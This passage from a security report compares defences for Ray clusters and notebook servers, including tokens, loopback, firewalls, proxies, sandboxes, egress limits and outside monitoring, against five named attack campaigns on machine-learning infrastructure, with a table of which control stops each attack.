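This order made the upgrade easier but protected the less valuable targets first. The default in 2.59 helps developers whose laptops the browser attack could reach. The large clusters that the ShadowRay intruders wanted don't get the same protection until their owners upgrade to 2.61. Saglam advises looking for old copies of Ray in container images, automated test systems and long-running notebook environments.

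### Keeping strangers away from the port

If a program listens only on loopback, a stranger on the internet can't connect to it, even if its login has flaws. The researcher reaches it through an SSH tunnel, which also encrypts the token in transit. Saglam recommends loopback for Ray on laptops too, because a dashboard that listens on every address is open to the whole office or home network.

Loopback works best for one machine. A larger Ray cluster can't keep all its ports on loopback, because its nodes have to accept connections from one another. Putting the dashboard on loopback doesn't close the separate port used by the job agent, the process SANSAR's operator used to get in. Loopback also doesn't separate people who share a machine, so a notebook server there still needs its token.

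The SSH tunnel takes the researcher a little time to set up whenever she connects or her laptop wakes from sleep. The bigger drawback is that it makes collaboration harder, because everyone who wants to see a chart needs an SSH account, which usually gives them access to much more than the chart.

A firewall can protect every program behind it, including programs with flaws that nobody has found yet. A rule that let in only the lab's addresses would have stopped the marimo intruders on the day the maintainers published the flaw, before most owners could install the fix. But the rule has to cover all of Ray's ports, and it can't stop an intruder who already controls a machine inside the network or a web page that sends requests through a developer's browser.

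Firewall rules inconvenience researchers very little until they travel and need a VPN or a new rule. In August 2026 Saglam called isolation and authentication "complementary controls, not alternatives to each other", while Anyscale had warned in its 2023 response against relying on a login at all.

### Separate logins for separate people

An authenticating proxy is a server that checks who sent each request and passes it on only if that person has permission. It can solve several of the token's problems. Each person has an account, so the lab can remove the departing student without restarting the cluster. The proxy can also let some users read logs but not submit jobs.

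The proxy would also have stopped the marimo attack if it checked WebSocket connections, because the intruder would have had to pass it before reaching the faulty terminal. But the proxy doesn't help if intruders can bypass it, for example by connecting directly to Ray when port 8265 is still open to the internet.

Authentication is more of a burden for automated work than for people, who can log in through a web page. A script that submits jobs overnight needs its own credential and somewhere to keep it. When Ray's token authentication is off, its dashboard rejects requests that carry an "Authorization" header, which many proxies add. A lab that already has a proxy and turns off Ray's token authentication has to make the proxy remove that header before forwarding requests.

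JupyterHub gives each person an account and a notebook server behind a shared login page. It would have kept the Qubitstrike intruder out of a Jupyter server that had no token. Running and updating it is reasonable for a university department but a lot of work for three people with one GPU machine. It doesn't protect a Ray cluster that can be reached without going through JupyterHub.

Anyscale says that KubeRay version 1.5.1 fully supports tokens on Kubernetes. KubeRay stores each token as a Kubernetes "Secret", an object that holds passwords and keys, and gives it to the cluster's nodes. Anyone who can read the Secret can get the token, so access depends partly on whom the administrator allows to read Secrets. Ray can also accept Kubernetes' own tokens, which can be different for each user.

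Kubernetes permissions can restrict who creates clusters and what a compromised notebook's account can do to other programs, but they don't restrict the code inside a job. Red Hat's commercial platform, OpenShift AI, has a feature that applies network isolation, authentication and access control to Ray clusters by default, so researchers don't have to set them up. This helps only people whose employer runs such a platform, and it gives them less freedom to change the network when an experiment needs it.

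Mutual TLS, which makes both ends of a connection show certificates, protects only part of Ray. Ray's setting covers connections between its components and connections from Ray Client, but the dashboard and the Jobs API use ordinary HTTP. A cluster with mutual TLS can therefore still accept a stranger's job on port 8265. An operator who wants certificates there has to require them at a proxy. Certificates also take more work than a token, because someone has to issue one to each machine and renew it, and an expired certificate can halt a training run.

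### Limiting what a job can do

An intruder's job normally has the same access as the owner's jobs, so the owner can reduce the damage by giving every job less access. A training job needs to read its dataset and write its checkpoints, but it seldom needs to read every storage bucket the company owns, rent new machines or open a password store. In the May 2026 marimo attack, a cloud credential that could read only one dataset would not have let the intruder into AWS Secrets Manager, which held the key to the next machine.

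Restricting write access also helps. If each job can change only its own run's folder, an intruder who gets in through one experiment can't replace another's checkpoints. Most of the effort comes at the start, when somebody has to work out what access each project needs. After that, researchers notice the limits when a job runs for several hours and then fails because it lacks permission to save its results.

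Limits on outgoing connections could have disrupted nearly every campaign. Qubitstrike downloaded its main script and used Telegram to send out stolen credentials, SANSAR received commands through Tor, and miners have to connect to a pool to earn anything.

However, researchers often need the same sites that intruders use. The ShadowRay 2.0 intruders kept their code on GitLab and then GitHub, and one marimo intruder used Hugging Face. A list of approved sites that lets researchers install packages and download models would probably have allowed the intruders' downloads too. Keeping an internal copy of approved packages and models makes it possible to block these sites, but researchers then have to wait for someone to add anything missing.

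DNS lookups are another gap, because machines can often still make them through the cloud provider's DNS server when a firewall blocks direct outbound connections. The test job that ShadowRay's intruders used needed only a lookup to report back, so it could have done so from a cluster with no other outbound access.

A sandbox restricts code more tightly by separating it from the rest of the machine. gVisor, a sandbox made by Google, handles many of a program's requests itself instead of passing them to the machine's kernel. This would make it much harder for code inside the sandbox to install a kernel module like SANSAR's. Sandboxes used to be slow to start in large numbers, but *gVisor sandboxes for Ray clusters on GKE* (Kim and Moritz, 2026) reports starting 100,000 in 17.3 seconds on Google's hosted Kubernetes service. Google sells that service, and the figure does not measure security.

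A sandbox restricts only the code inside it. If a lab uses sandboxes for risky tasks but runs Ray outside them, a job that an attacker submits directly to Ray also runs outside them. A cryptocurrency miner can also run inside a sandbox that has a GPU and can connect to the mining pool.

### Looking from outside

An outside test can find an exposed port before an intruder does. Anyscale's port checker became a Ray command in version 2.11.0, according to Ray's *Releases*. A researcher can run it in almost no time. It would probably have caught the small lab's overly wide firewall rule, but only if somebody had run it after the rule changed. It also can't detect whether a port requires a credential.

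InfoQ's *Shopify Overexposed Scans GKE Ingresses and Cloud Run for Exposure* (2026) describes an internal tool that Shopify, an e-commerce company, built to find services people can reach from the internet without authentication. A central scan doesn't depend on each researcher remembering to run a test. Shopify's tool examines two kinds of service on Google's cloud, so it would miss a Ray head node running on an ordinary rented virtual machine.

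Monitoring from outside a machine matters more when an intruder can falsify the machine's own readings, as SANSAR's operator did with those from a GPU. Three sources of data are useful, but each misses some activity.

Routers and cloud providers can record which addresses a machine contacts, for how long, and how much data it sends, and an intruder on the machine can't edit those records. A miner sends little data but stays connected to its pool for days. An intruder could copy out a large model through a reverse shell over several weeks, too slowly to trigger an alarm based on volume, though an alarm for very long connections might catch it. Intruders who use Tor or a popular website are harder to detect.

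A power meter can reveal mining that SANSAR's altered library hides. On a server with eight Nvidia H100s, the library would report between 100 and 200 watts per GPU, or 800 to 1,600 watts in total. Each H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so a miner running all eight at full power would really draw 5,600 watts. A meter on the server's power supply would therefore show at least 4,000 watts more than the library reports. The server's owner can make this comparison, but a customer who rents a virtual machine usually can't see the meter. Many cloud dashboards get their GPU figures from a program inside the machine, so they would show the same false numbers.

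Billing alerts are a good way to catch stolen credentials but a poor way to catch a miner on a machine that the owner already pays for. A machine that rents for $98 an hour costs the same whether it is idle or mining. The bill rises when the autoscaler adds nodes, the machine sends out a lot of data, or someone uses stolen keys to rent more machines or call a paid AI model.

Outside monitoring barely affects a researcher's work, but somebody has to read the alerts and know which jobs were supposed to be running. Legitimate training jobs can look like attacks because they also run GPUs at full power and move large files at night. Monitoring is also slow compared with some thefts. The first marimo intruder had the decoy's credentials about 13 minutes after connecting.

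### The controls against five attacks

The table assumes the owner had set up each control properly before the attack. "Stops" means the control blocks the route the attackers used, and "limits" means it reduces the harm or helps the owner find the problem.

| Control | ShadowRay | Browser attack on loopback | Qubitstrike | Marimo flaw | SANSAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program's own token | Stops: jobs need the token (Ray had none until 2.52) | Stops: the web page doesn't have the token | Stops: Jupyter's terminal needs the token | Does nothing: marimo's terminal didn't check it | Stops: Ray's agents check it too |
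| Prompt updates | Does nothing: no fixed version existed | Stops: Ray 2.52.0 has the fix | Does nothing: no bug was involved | Stops: marimo 0.23.0 has the fix | Does nothing unless the update also turns on the token |
| Loopback and an SSH tunnel | Stops: strangers can't reach the dashboard | Does nothing: the request comes from the same machine | Stops: strangers can't connect | Stops: strangers can't connect | Limits: job agents in larger clusters still listen on the network |
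| Firewall rules | Stops: they block port 8265 | Does nothing: the browser is already inside | Stops: they block the notebook's port | Stops: they block the notebook's port | Stops: they can block the job agent's port |
| Authenticating proxy | Stops: intruders need an account | Does nothing: the page reaches Ray directly | Stops: intruders need an account | Stops: the proxy checks users before marimo does | Limits: it may cover only the dashboard |
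| JupyterHub | Does nothing: it doesn't control Ray | Does nothing: it doesn't control Ray | Stops: users log in first | Does nothing unless marimo runs behind it | Does nothing: it doesn't control Ray |
| Kubernetes login and permissions | Stops: each caller needs a valid token | Does nothing: the laptop is outside Kubernetes | Limits: the notebook's account can do less | Limits: the notebook's account can do less | Stops: each caller needs a valid token |
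| Ray's mutual TLS | Does nothing: jobs arrive over HTTP | Does nothing: the request uses HTTP | Does nothing: Jupyter is a separate program | Does nothing: marimo is a separate program | Does nothing: the agent accepts jobs over HTTP |
| Limits on files, cloud roles and outgoing connections | Limits: miners can't reach their pools | Does nothing on most laptops: the code has the developer's own access | Limits: the script can't send credentials out | Limits: stolen keys open fewer systems | Limits: it can block Tor and mining pools |
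| Anyscale's port checker | Limits: it can find the open dashboard | Does nothing: no port is exposed | Does nothing: it tests only Ray's ports | Does nothing: it tests only Ray's ports | Limits: it may find the agent's port |
| Monitoring from outside | Limits: it shows traffic to mining pools | Limits: an office network may record later connections | Limits: it shows traffic to pools and Telegram | Limits: credentials may be gone before anyone looks | Limits: a power meter can contradict the false readings |

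No single defence stops all five attacks. A program's own token and a firewall come closest, stopping four each. The token misses the marimo attack and the firewall misses the browser attack, so a cluster with both is protected against all five. For the three attacks that both defences stop, an intruder would need a mistake in each.

### Will researchers leave these controls on?

Several of these controls slow research down, so researchers may switch them off. Someone who has lost an afternoon to a missing token may disable authentication to meet a deadline and never turn it back on. Some Jupyter users already disable token authentication by setting an empty token.

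The sample that Hou and colleagues tested suggests that most people who put Jupyter on the internet keep some form of login, even though many of them presumably care about convenience. Ray's token is more trouble than Jupyter's because it has to be on every machine in the cluster, so more people may turn it off.

Ray's developers have made turning off authentication less tempting. A user has to change the setting on every node and every client, which can take about as much work as copying the token to them. But with Ray's launcher, one line in the configuration file turns authentication off for the whole cluster, and that line can spread through copied templates, as Jupyter's empty token does.

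The controls most likely to last are those that someone other than the researchers sets up once, such as KubeRay's automatic tokens, a cloud role with narrow permissions or a central scan. Lists of approved websites are more likely to be abandoned, because they interrupt researchers whenever a project needs a site that isn't on the list.

Researchers can also bypass a control without switching it off. Someone who can't reach a notebook from home might use a tunneling service that gives a private port a public web address. The machine opens the connection from inside, so a firewall that blocks only incoming traffic doesn't stop it, and the notebook server can still listen only on loopback. Anyone who finds the address can then reach the server, and unless the tunneling service requires its own login, only the notebook's token keeps them out.
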